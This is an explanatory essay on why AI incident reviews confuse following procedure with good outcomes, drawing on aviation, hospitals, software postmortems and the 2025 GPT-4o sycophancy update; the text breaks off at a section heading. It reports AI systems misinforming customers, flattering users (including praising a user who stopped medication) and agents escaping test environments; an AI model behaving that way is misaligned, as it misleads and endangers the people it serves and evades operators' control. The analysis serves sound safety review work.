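# When AI incident reviews treat following procedure as proof of a correct outcome

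## What an incident review can ask

An incident review is an organisation's account of what went wrong, why it happened and what will change. When the incident involves an AI system, the review often includes a finding about procedure, for instance that staff ran the required tests or sent the required alert. Organisations sometimes present that finding as if it also showed that the procedure was good and the result was acceptable.

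An invented case shows how following procedure can still lead to a bad outcome. A travel insurer runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their policies. Under the insurer's procedure for updates, an engineer tests the new version on 400 questions and releases it if at least 95% of the answers are right. An engineer runs the test, the new version scores 97%, and she releases it. Over the next four days, the chatbot wrongly tells 31 customers with heart conditions that their policies cover them abroad. One of them has a heart attack in Lisbon and comes home with a $40,000 hospital bill.

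The procedure question is whether people and systems followed the rules. Here they did, fully. The adequacy question is whether the rules were good enough, given what people knew when they applied them. They probably were not, because none of the 400 test questions concerned medical exclusions, and the insurer's complaints desk had logged two wrong answers on exclusions the month before. The outcome question is what resulted, whom it affected, and whether it was acceptable. This outcome was not acceptable, because thirty-one people held false beliefs about their cover and one of them lost $40,000.

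If the two complaints had never been made and no chatbot of this kind had ever gone wrong on exclusions, the procedure might have been adequate, but the outcome would be just as bad. The insurer could truthfully announce that the update passed every required test before release, but that would establish only that the procedure was followed.

The phrase "what people knew" also leaves the reviewer to choose whose knowledge counts. The complaints desk knew about the wrong answers but the engineer did not, so the reviewer can fault the company's rules without faulting her.

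### Incidents, near misses and postmortems

Official definitions of an incident differ. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, human rights and similar legal protections, property, communities or the environment. Under the same definitions, an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss, is an AI hazard. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) kept both definitions.

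*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, focuses on control instead of harm. It covers AI agents, which are systems that act on their own in pursuit of a goal. (It uses "super intelligence" for what most people call AI.) A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task, or the operator's means of human oversight, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A control near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

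An agent that breaks out of its test environment, affects nothing outside it and is shut down has caused a control incident under the US agencies' definition, but at most a hazard under the OECD's. The insurer's customers lost money but its chatbot took no action beyond its limits, so that case is an incident for the OECD but not a control incident for the US agencies. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also counts cyberattacks that target AI systems as incidents. The most useful working definition covers both harm and loss of control. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its operator intended or authorised. A near miss is an event that did no harm but could foreseeably have led to an incident.

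Software companies call an incident review a postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from its handbook on running large online services, defines one as a written record of an incident, its impact, the actions taken in response, the root causes, and the follow-up to prevent a recurrence. This definition includes the impact, which belongs to the outcome question, but not whether anyone followed procedure. Google Cloud's *Conduct thorough postmortems* adds that the goal is to learn from mistakes, not to assign blame. In a "blameless" postmortem, reviewers look for causes in systems and do not punish individuals, so that people report candidly.

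O'Reilly's *Postmortems*, a chapter in another book for engineers, notes that organisations also use "root cause analysis" and "incident review" as names for the same exercise. The term "root cause analysis" is worth keeping for a narrower meaning, a structured search for the conditions that made an incident possible. At the insurer, such a search would cover the missing test questions and the complaints that never reached the people who write those questions, as well as the engineer who released a faulty version.

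### Four combinations of procedure and outcome

Leaving adequacy aside for now, the insurer's engineer either runs the tests or skips them, and the update either misleads customers or does not.

If someone tests an update and its release goes well, that gives a reviewer only a little support for the procedure. Most updates may be harmless, in which case most releases would have gone well without the tests.

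Suppose an engineer skips the tests and the update turns out to be harmless. The good result does not justify skipping them, because she had no way of knowing the update would be harmless. The reviewer does learn that an engineer can release an update without testing it, and can then ask how often this happens. One harmless skip is very weak evidence that the tests are unnecessary, but a few hundred would be worth taking seriously.

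Suppose the engineer skips the tests and customers get wrong answers. Before reviewers call the skipped tests the cause, they need some reason to think the tests would have caught the fault. At this insurer, none of the 400 test questions covered exclusions, so running them would not have caught it. She broke a rule and may deserve a reprimand, but if the review ends there, the fault will remain, and the next engineer will run the tests and release it again.

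The remaining case is the insurer's, in which the procedure was followed and the outcome was bad. Either the rule is defective, or it is sound and this was one of the failures that any sound rule lets through. Compliance is equally consistent with both, so more proof of it does not help the reviewer tell them apart. The reviewer needs to know how reliably the tests catch this kind of fault.

It is hard to learn from incident reviews alone whether releases cause harm more often when engineers run the tests or when they don't. Baron and Hershey (1988) remark in passing, in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. The files on harmful releases will include many cases where engineers ran the tests and many where they didn't, but comparing the failure rates also requires counting the releases that caused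 no harm.

### What a passed test is worth

Some invented numbers help here. Suppose that one update in ten is harmful, and that the tests flag 70% of harmful updates and, by mistake, 5% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 updates, 100 are harmful. The tests flag 70 of those, and 30 pass. Of the 900 harmless updates the tests flag 45, and 855 pass. So 885 updates pass in all, and 30 of them are harmful:

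P(harmful | pass) = (0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.030 / 0.885 ≈ 3.4%

An update that passes has about a 3.4% chance of being harmful, down from 10%. Of the 115 flagged updates, 70 (61%) are harmful, so releasing one of those would be unwise.

Now suppose that the tests do not measure the harmful behaviour at all, but still flag 5% of both harmful and harmless updates for unrelated reasons. Then 95 of the 100 harmful updates pass, along with the same 855 harmless ones, so 10% of the 950 passing updates are harmful. That is the same share as before testing, so the engineer learns nothing from the pass about whether an update is harmful, although the result on her screen looks the same as it would if the tests did measure the behaviour.

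The important comparison is between how often harmful updates pass the tests and how often harmless ones do. Harmless updates pass 95% of the time with both sets of tests, while harmful ones pass 30% of the time with the useful tests and 95% with the blind ones. A company's tests can be excellent at catching factual errors or abusive language and still pass updates with some other fault as often as harmless ones. This became a practical concern for OpenAI with a 2025 update to its GPT-4o model.

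All of this concerns a forecast. Once 31 customers have had wrong answers, the chance that the update was harmful is no longer 3.4% or 10%. It is 100%, and no test result from the previous Tuesday can bring it down. A company that answers evidence of harm by citing the pass is quoting the weather forecast to someone who is already wet. (Where people still dispute whether any harm happened, a pass on a relevant test does keep some weight, because the question is still open.)

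### Why judge people by procedure at all

The same arithmetic supports a decent defense of the engineer. Even with the useful tests, about one in thirty updates that pass is harmful. If she releases one a week and does everything right, she will still release a harmful one once or twice a year on average, so dismissing her for it would be punishing her for bad luck.

Judging engineers by whether they followed the rules also treats identical conduct alike. Suppose two engineers run the same tests and both see a pass, but one of their updates turns out to be harmful. If their manager judges by results, one of them loses her job for doing the same thing as her colleague. Judging by the rules avoids this, and both engineers can know beforehand what the company expects of them. But it also protects an employee who knows that a rule is defective and follows it anyway to avoid blame.

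The remaining argument is that people are bad at judging decisions when they know how they turned out. Baron and Hershey tested this at the University of Pennsylvania. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), with instructions to judge the quality of the thinking. In one case, a physician decided to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop work. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Judging a decision worse because it turned out badly, when the information behind it was the same, is called outcome bias.

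Twenty students is a small sample, and they gave both versions the same rating in nearly half of the matched pairs. The other four experiments ruled out various explanations for the gap.

- In the second, 41 students also rated the arguments for and against each decision. A bad result made the arguments against it look weightier, but only for some of the physicians' decisions, so shifting attention cannot be the whole explanation.
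- The third used gambles, where no hidden medical knowledge could matter. A man turns down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, his choice averaged 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.
- In the fourth, Baron and Hershey counted ratings only from students who said that outcomes should not affect them. The gap shrank but persisted, and it extended to predictions of how competent the physician would be in future.
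- In the fifth, 111 members of a class said whether they would let another student choose between card decks on their behalf. Some read that the student drew from a deck of unknown make-up, lost, sensibly switched to an ordinary deck, and lost again. Of those 29 readers, 12 became less willing to let the student choose and 3 became more willing, although switching after a loss was the better play.

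Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants gave the physician's decision an average rating of 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. This gap is wider than in 1988, but the researchers warn against comparing effect sizes across the two designs. Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count, and the gap appeared among them too. Many people apparently do not see considering the outcome as a bias, since participants rated its importance above 4 out of 5 on average.

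In hindsight bias, knowing the result changes people's view of what the odds were, whereas outcome bias can operate even when everyone agrees on the odds. The classic demonstration is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a medical journal's reprint of a 1975 paper. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible endings. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the endings as true, with a different ending for each group, so three of these four groups read a false ending. In all 24 comparisons, students rated the ending they had been given as more probable than the uninformed group did, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The estimate for a British victory was 33.8% in the uninformed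 group and 57.2% in the group told that the British had won.

Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In a third experiment, students had to guess how uninformed students elsewhere had answered, which is close to what a reviewer does when working out what an engineer could have foreseen. Students who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not.

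Attempts to replicate this paper have had mixed results, so it would be unwise to rely on its exact percentages. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an atlas of replication studies, lists a success from 2021 with 890 participants and failures from 2024 and 2025. There is stronger evidence for hindsight bias in the wider literature. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research (2025)* reports that later studies found it in many experimental and real-world settings. It also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might. The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) gives roughly similar advice, telling staff who review cases to consider what was known at the time of a decision before they comment on it.

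### Blaming a person and changing a rule

These findings concern judgements of decisions already made. Baron and Hershey told their subjects everything the physician knew, so the patient's death was no further evidence about the physician. Baron and Hershey name two situations in which an outcome is fair evidence, one of which is when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew. They add that outcomes are especially useful in this situation when decision makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators. Outsiders reading a company's account of its own incident are often in something like that position.

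The other is where similar decisions lie ahead and nobody is sure of the odds. Baron and Hershey illustrate this with a deck of cards. A player who doesn't know the proportion of red cards learns something about it from each draw, but a player who uses an ordinary deck and puts each card back learns nothing. Similarly, an insurer that knew from measurement that its tests miss 30% of harmful updates would learn little from one more miss, while an insurer that had never checked would learn more.

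The invented numbers show how much the insurer could learn from a review. Suppose it thinks its tests are equally likely to be the useful kind, which let 30% of harmful updates through, or the blind kind, which let 95% through. If a harmful update then passes, the probability that the tests are blind rises from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30), or 76%. If a second one passes and the two failures are independent, the probability rises to about 91%. This matters for whether the next engineer should rely on a pass, but it doesn't reflect on the engineer in this case, who saw the same pass either way.

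Fischhoff similarly concludes that some failures are inevitable when information is limited. He argues that berating the decision-makers for these failures is unjust, and that it is also self-defeating unless someone acknowledges the system's weakness and works on it.

Hindsight can still distort the adequacy question when reviewers use that question to blame whoever wrote the rules. After Lisbon, the two complaints about exclusions look like an obvious warning. If the complaints desk logged 300 complaints that month, about everything from refunds to spelling, the warning was much less obvious beforehand, and a fair reviewer would read the whole log before deciding that someone should have noticed. The insurer can decide whether to add exclusion questions to the tests without settling whether anyone should have noticed. It doesn't need to rely on probabilities either, because someone can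 read the 400 questions and see what they leave out.

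## What aviation, hospitals and software teams found about compliance and safety

American law separates investigating why a transport accident happened from deciding who is to blame. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines, and has recently begun investigating robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses. Federal regulations (*49 C.F.R. § 831.4*) define its investigations as fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties that are not conducted to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame.

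The board is also independent of the people whose rules it may have to criticise. It belongs to neither the Department of Transportation nor the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that certifies aircraft (NTSB, 2024). An investigator inside the FAA could check whether an airline had followed FAA rules, but would be in an awkward position if the rules themselves were at fault.

According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, investigators first decide whether to launch an investigation, then gather evidence at the scene and elsewhere, including maintenance records, flight logs and interviews. Specialists work out the sequence of events and determine a probable cause, and either the board members adopt the report at a public meeting or an office director approves it. The NTSB tries to finish within 12 to 24 months. It covers about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents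 a year, partly by bringing in companies and other organisations as "parties" to the investigation. These companies often know the equipment best, but they may also have the most to lose from the findings.

The report usually leads to recommendations, and staff then track what each recipient does about them. The board is not a regulator and can only recommend, as Christopher Hart, a former chairman, told an audience. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the NTSB (2019) sent the FAA recommendations and asked for a reply within 90 days.

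### What the 737 MAX certification checked

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of a jet that dated from 1967. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push the nose up when the plane met the oncoming air at a steep angle. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure that angle. On both flights the sensor read far too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

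The FAA then convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of 28 specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, with Hart as chair. The panel's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) closely examines the Changed Product Rule. This rule lets a manufacturer certify a new version of an old aircraft by showing that the changed parts, and the parts those changes affect, meet the requirements, without reassessing the rest of the aircraft. The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process. It found that the process worked for separate changes but did not deal adequately with their cumulative effects, or with how systems and crew interact.

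Boeing had carried the angle sensors over from the previous 737, and adding MCAS did not alter them, but MCAS depended on them. The rule covered only changes and the areas they affected, so it did not require Boeing to consider how unchanged parts of the aircraft, such as these sensors, could affect the new software. The panel recommended extending the rule to cover "areas affecting a change".

The FAA also had an incomplete picture of MCAS. Boeing had spread the description of the system across several documents, and did not update some of them when it extended MCAS to low-speed flight. The panel believed that if FAA specialists had fully understood the system, they would probably have required a separate analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls.

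### The assumption about pilots

Certification also relied on an assumption about how fast pilots react. Under FAA guidance, test pilots wait before correcting a fault they know is coming, commonly one second to recognise it and three to react. The panel found that manufacturers seemed to use these four seconds to predict how fast airline pilots would react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so a false activation would move it just over one degree in four seconds, which a pilot could easily overcome. On the two flights that crashed, the first false activation lasted nine or ten seconds, long enough at that rate to move the stabiliser about two and a half degrees, and more activations followed.

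The panel looked for studies supporting the four seconds and found none. The three-second part dates to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. FAA studies had found that general aviation pilots, who fly outside the airlines, can take many seconds and sometimes minutes to notice a malfunction and respond. A NASA study found that airline pilots were also much slower than the guidance suggests, even when they expected the event. Manufacturers could use the usual recognition time without justifying it, because they had to justify only times shorter than one second.

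According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing tested how pilots in a flight simulator responded when the stabiliser moved as MCAS would move it, but did not simulate the sensor failure that might activate MCAS. A false reading from the sensor also shakes the captain's control column, as if the aircraft were about to stall, and triggers warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The crews of the two flights that crashed had to sort through all of these warnings, none of which the simulator pilots faced.

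Boeing classed a false activation as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", and the grade determined how much protection the design needed. The assumptions behind that grade, including that pilots would act immediately, were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance. The test had a real purpose and Boeing carried it out, but it could not show whether pilots would recognise the problem among several alarms.

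Among its seven recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and to develop proper methods for checking assumptions about pilots. French investigators had raised a similar concern in 2012 about Air France flight 447, an Airbus whose crew could not work out what had gone wrong from a series of failure messages. They recommended that the European regulator study a dedicated warning. The regulator's response was graded "partially adequate", and the file had closed by 2 February 2019, five weeks before the Ethiopian crash. The French recommendation concerned a different manufacturer and fault, so it would be a stretch to say that a better response would have saved anyone, but it shows how little investigators can do after making a recommendation.

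### How Boeing and the FAA defended the certification

Boeing and the FAA both reviewed compliance in the months between the crashes. A draft FAA review of MCAS, dated 8 February 2019, found no breach of FAA regulations. On 1 March, nine days before the second crash, Boeing wrote to the FAA that there had been "no process violation or non-compliance". The letter is among the evidence in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Boeing was defending four decisions in particular:

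- It had removed MCAS from the pilots' operating manual.
- It had judged repeated false activations to be no worse than a single one.
- It had not analysed what would happen if one angle sensor failed and the other then gave false readings, because it considered this extremely unlikely.
- It had not redone its failure analyses after changing the design of MCAS.

The FAA and Boeing had both relied on more than compliance. The FAA had ordered new instructions for pilots nine days after the first crash, and Boeing was working on a software update. But the compliance findings did not help them decide whether the MAX should keep flying, because Boeing could have written much the same letter the day before Lion Air flight 610 took off.

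Boeing later conceded to the committee that it had relied on "well-accepted, industry-wide assumptions" about pilots, and that these had proved inaccurate in the two accidents. The committee replied that Boeing had evidence against those assumptions as early as 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing recorded this in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but did not share it with the FAA, airlines or pilots, and no rule required it to. One pilot's response in one scenario does not establish how pilots generally behave, but it was better evidence than any the panel could find for the four-second assumption.

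Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, found it "mind-boggling" that Boeing and the FAA had both judged the certification compliant, WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reported. His committee treats two crashes of a compliant aircraft in under five months as clear evidence that the regulatory system is flawed. That inference needs some support, since a bad outcome after correct procedure can also be bad luck. Hart's letter to the FAA gives a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. At that rate, two crashes would be expected over five or six million flights, and the MAX had flown far fewer in its 22 months of service. The shared cause matters more than the number of crashes, because both began with a false reading from one sensor and continued with the same software, a combination that adequate requirements should have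 prevented.

The MAX may not have met every requirement. The panel could not determine how Boeing had shown compliance with one rule on autopilots, and it asked the FAA to look again at two others, on stalls and on the flight manual. People who cite the MAX as a fully compliant but unsafe aircraft therefore go a little further than the panel did.

The panel found some evidence that attention to compliance had displaced attention to safety. Some Boeing engineers described their work as meeting individual requirements, without necessarily understanding the safety reasons for them. The panel also thought the many small details in certification might leave less opportunity for an overall view. But Boeing was competing hard with Airbus at the time, and in a 2016 company survey, 39% of responding employees who certified designs on the FAA's behalf said they had experienced undue pressure. That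 pressure could explain a good deal of what went wrong, and the two investigations don't separate its effect from that of a compliance mindset.

### Root-cause analyses in hospitals

Hospitals usually investigate themselves. Since 1997, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has required root-cause analyses after the most serious events. In *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (2017), Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues studied 302 of these analyses from one 750-bed teaching hospital, covering 2001 to 2008. A typical team had six to eight members, including medical and nursing leaders from the departments involved. It met once or twice and finished within 30 to 60 days.

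The teams proposed remedies in only 106 of the 302 cases. The most common type was training, at 20% of remedies, followed by changes to a process (19.6%) and "policy reinforcement" (15.2%), which means reminding staff of a policy that already exists. (The paper's abstract counts 731 remedies and its main text 499. The reported average of 4.7 per case fits the lower number, so the percentages are best treated as approximate.)

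In most or all of the 196 cases without remedies, teams seem to have closed the case with the verdict "standard of care met, no action needed". Some of these patients surely had complications that no hospital could have prevented. But the verdict combines two different findings, that staff did what the hospital expected of them and that the hospital has nothing to change.

Kellogg and colleagues quote from the review of a case in which a surgical team left a sponge inside a patient, although the hospital had a policy of counting sponges to prevent this. The reviewers wrote that the policy was "effective as written despite this occurrence", partly blamed human error, and proposed re-emphasising the policy at staff meetings. They may have been right about the policy, but to know, they would have needed some idea of how often a count misses a sponge, and the quoted passage includes no such figure.

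The hospital kept finding objects left inside patients throughout the eight years, even though it analysed each case. Kellogg and colleagues blame weak remedies, using a ranking from safety engineering. The best remedy designs the hazard out, the next best puts a physical guard in front of it, and the weakest warns people about it. A scanner that detects tagged sponges is closer to a guard, while a reminder at a staff meeting is a warning. Their explanation is plausible, but the hospital was doing about 35,000 operations a year, and even a very good policy would miss an occasional sponge. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many objects would have been left behind if the hospital had done no analyses. The researchers acknowledge that no trial has tested whether root-cause analysis works.

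The preference for training does not seem limited to one hospital. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) examined two years of analyses of serious events from 43 public hospitals and institutes in Hong Kong. Training and education accounted for 466 recommendations, or 61%, while only 5% concerned revising a policy or guideline. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) rated 1,137 recommendations from 227 analyses in the Australian state of Victoria, classing 8% as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak. These ratings are also judgements about the type of remedy, and do not measure whether patients suffered less harm afterwards.

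The weaknesses of hospital reviews have less damning explanations than a fixation on procedure. A hospital team with a month and two meetings can order a training session, but it may have no authority to buy equipment or redesign an operating theatre. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) adds that the method's name encourages people to look for a single cause. A team drawn partly from the departments under review is also poorly placed to say that a department's policy is bad. The NTSB's independence and long timetable avoid some of these problems, but no hospital could afford an investigation like that for every lost surgical sponge.

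### Blameless postmortems in software

Google's handbook for engineers credits healthcare and aviation with the idea of blameless incident reviews. It advises teams to decide beforehand what will trigger a postmortem. Typical triggers are an outage that users notice, any data loss, an engineer having to step in (for example, to undo a release), a slow recovery, and a problem that monitoring missed. None of these requires that anyone broke a rule. A hospital team could stop at "standard of care met", but a software team has to write a postmortem even if the release that took its service down had passed every test.

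The handbook includes a sample postmortem for an imaginary search engine for Shakespeare's works, which fails for 66 minutes when a newly discovered sonnet brings a rush of visitors. The postmortem describes the impact, gives a minute-by-minute timeline, and separates the root cause (a fault already present in the software) from the trigger (the surge of traffic that exposed it). Each follow-up action has a named owner and a tracking number so that someone can later check whether it was done. The postmortem also has a section on where the team got lucky, which is a good way to catch a near miss within an incident.

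The main benefit is candour. In one story from the handbook, an engineer told a company meeting that a release he had tested thoroughly had still taken down a critical service for four minutes, until he reversed it. He received two bonuses from colleagues and a round of applause. An engineer who expected to be fired might have spent those four minutes looking for a way to blame someone else instead of reversing the release.

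In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) compared eight hospital units and found that those with more open nurse managers had higher rates of detected drug errors. She attributed this largely to staff being more willing to report errors. The sample was very small, but the finding is a reason not to assume that fewer incident reports mean better safety.

But a blameless postmortem can leave a decision unjudged. The handbook advises writers to assume that everyone involved "did the right thing with the information they had". This assumption is a sensible courtesy to a tired engineer and protects against outcome bias, but it would need evidence to count as a finding, because a review sometimes has to establish whether people acted reasonably on what they knew. A postmortem of the 737 MAX could record that the pilots' manual omitted MCAS and assign someone to put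 it back, without examining why Boeing took it out or whether that choice was defensible.

Investigators can more safely avoid assigning blame when someone else is responsible for doing so. The NTSB works alongside courts, prosecutors and a regulator that can ground aircraft. Inside a software company, the postmortem may be the only written account of what happened, and its authors usually work for the managers whose decisions are in question. They can judge a decision without punishing anyone, for instance by writing that the team had enough information to delay the release and should have done so, but this takes some courage, and the blameless format does not require such judgments.

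### Safety work that cannot reveal danger

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, give a more general account of how compliance can mislead. They use the term "probative blindness" for cases where a safety activity, such as a test, audit or hazard analysis, makes people more confident in a system although it had no real capacity to show that the system was dangerous. This differs from ignoring a warning because the activity produces none, and the people who carry it out may be sincere and diligent.

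The imaginary insurer's blind tests are an extreme example. Each pass was worthless but gave the engineer another reason to feel safe, and this extra confidence causes the damage. A company with a pass on file is more likely to relax, whereas it might have released cautiously and watched the results if it knew it had not tested for something.

Boeing's simulator tests before the 737 MAX crashes could have revealed that pilots were not strong or quick enough to counter a moving stabiliser, but not that alarms would confuse them, because the simulator left those alarms out. The trouble came from treating a pass on the first point as a pass on both.

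Hindsight bias makes such an omission look obvious after an accident, so the argument is more useful beforehand. A manager can ask what test result would have stopped the release, and whether the test has ever produced one. If it never has, the test may be unable to detect faults, or the product may be very safe. Engineers can check the test by planting a known fault and seeing whether the test catches it. Some activities are useful even when they don't detect danger. Writing a hazard analysis, for example, can make engineers think about a design they would otherwise have copied, but the fact that they wrote one isn't evidence that the design is safe.

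### When procedures do reduce harm

None of this means that fewer procedures would make people safer. According to Hart's letter, US airlines had one passenger fatality in more than ten years under the certification system that also approved the MAX. Certification doesn't fully explain that record, but the MAX is a poor reason to conclude that checking aircraft against requirements is useless.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports what happened when hospitals in eight cities introduced a 19-item checklist. Staff stopped at three points to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the sponge count. Deaths fell from 1.5% among 3,733 patients before the change to 0.8% among 3,955 after it, and major complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study had no separate control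 group, so other improvements at the same hospitals could explain some of the decline.

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) addressed that weakness with a randomised trial in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. They introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, using the departments still waiting for it as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. Deaths across the two hospitals also fell, but chance could explain the small difference.

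A larger study found much less improvement. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The hospitals reported very high compliance. In *The Checklist Conundrum*, Leape (2014) thought the most likely explanation for the lack of improvement was that many teams had not really used the checklist. If so, the compliance figures measured how often someone ticked the boxes. Ontario's patients also already had far fewer deaths and complications than those in the first study, which left less room for improvement.

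A coached checklist programme in northern India changed what birth attendants did but made no detectable difference to the mothers and babies. *Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India* (Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial that randomly assigned 120 health facilities, with about 157,000 births, to the programme or to their usual practice. Observers watched some of the births, so the adherence figures did not depend on attendants ticking boxes. After two months, attendants in the checklist group carried out 73% of the recommended practices, against 42% in the comparison group. Yet the combined rate of deaths and serious maternal complications within a week was 15.1% with the programme and 15.3% without it. Reviewers who looked only at adherence would have judged the programme a success. It may have made no detectable difference because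 73% adherence was too low, or because the facilities lacked the skills and equipment to treat life-threatening complications.

Bloodstream infections fell in Michigan intensive care units after they adopted a short list of procedures for inserting and removing catheters, which included washing hands, disinfecting the skin and taking out catheters that patients no longer needed. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reports that the average infection rate across 103 units fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. This study also had no randomised control group, but each unit received regular figures on its own infections, so the unit would have found out if patients had kept getting infected even though staff followed every step.

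## The GPT-4o update that passed its release tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that had done well in its release tests, then withdrew it within days because the chatbot flattered people. Michigan's intensive care units had counted the infections they were trying to prevent, but OpenAI had no comparable count of flattery.

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) includes a more worrying reply to a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT told this user that it was proud of them.

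Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear even when it is false or bad for them. OpenAI counted flattery as sycophancy, along with validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, because this was the quickest way to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

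That week OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a much fuller postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Most of what outsiders know about the release process comes from this postmortem.

### How the training changed

OpenAI makes an update like this by further training a model that has already learned from a large body of text. It first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover things like whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses how much weight each signal gets.

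The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the frank reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If it has 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Training then makes flattery more likely, even though the frank reply still scores higher on the primary signal.

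The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. The 737 MAX panel had found a similar weakness in aircraft certification.

This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI offered it tentatively and published no experiment that removed the new signal and measured the difference. Later research on other models complicates it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in several families of open-weight models. Sycophancy rose between the initial and final models in every family, but training on people's preferences was not the main reason. Some kinds, such as excessive validation, jumped earlier, when the models learned from example responses. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*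 (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of models from five families. Before this later training, models rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but afterward every model did so to some extent.

Neither study tested GPT-4o, and OpenAI was explaining why one version was worse than the previous one, a narrower question than where sycophancy comes from. But the studies suggest that removing the thumbs signal would still leave a good deal of sycophancy.

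### What each release check could detect

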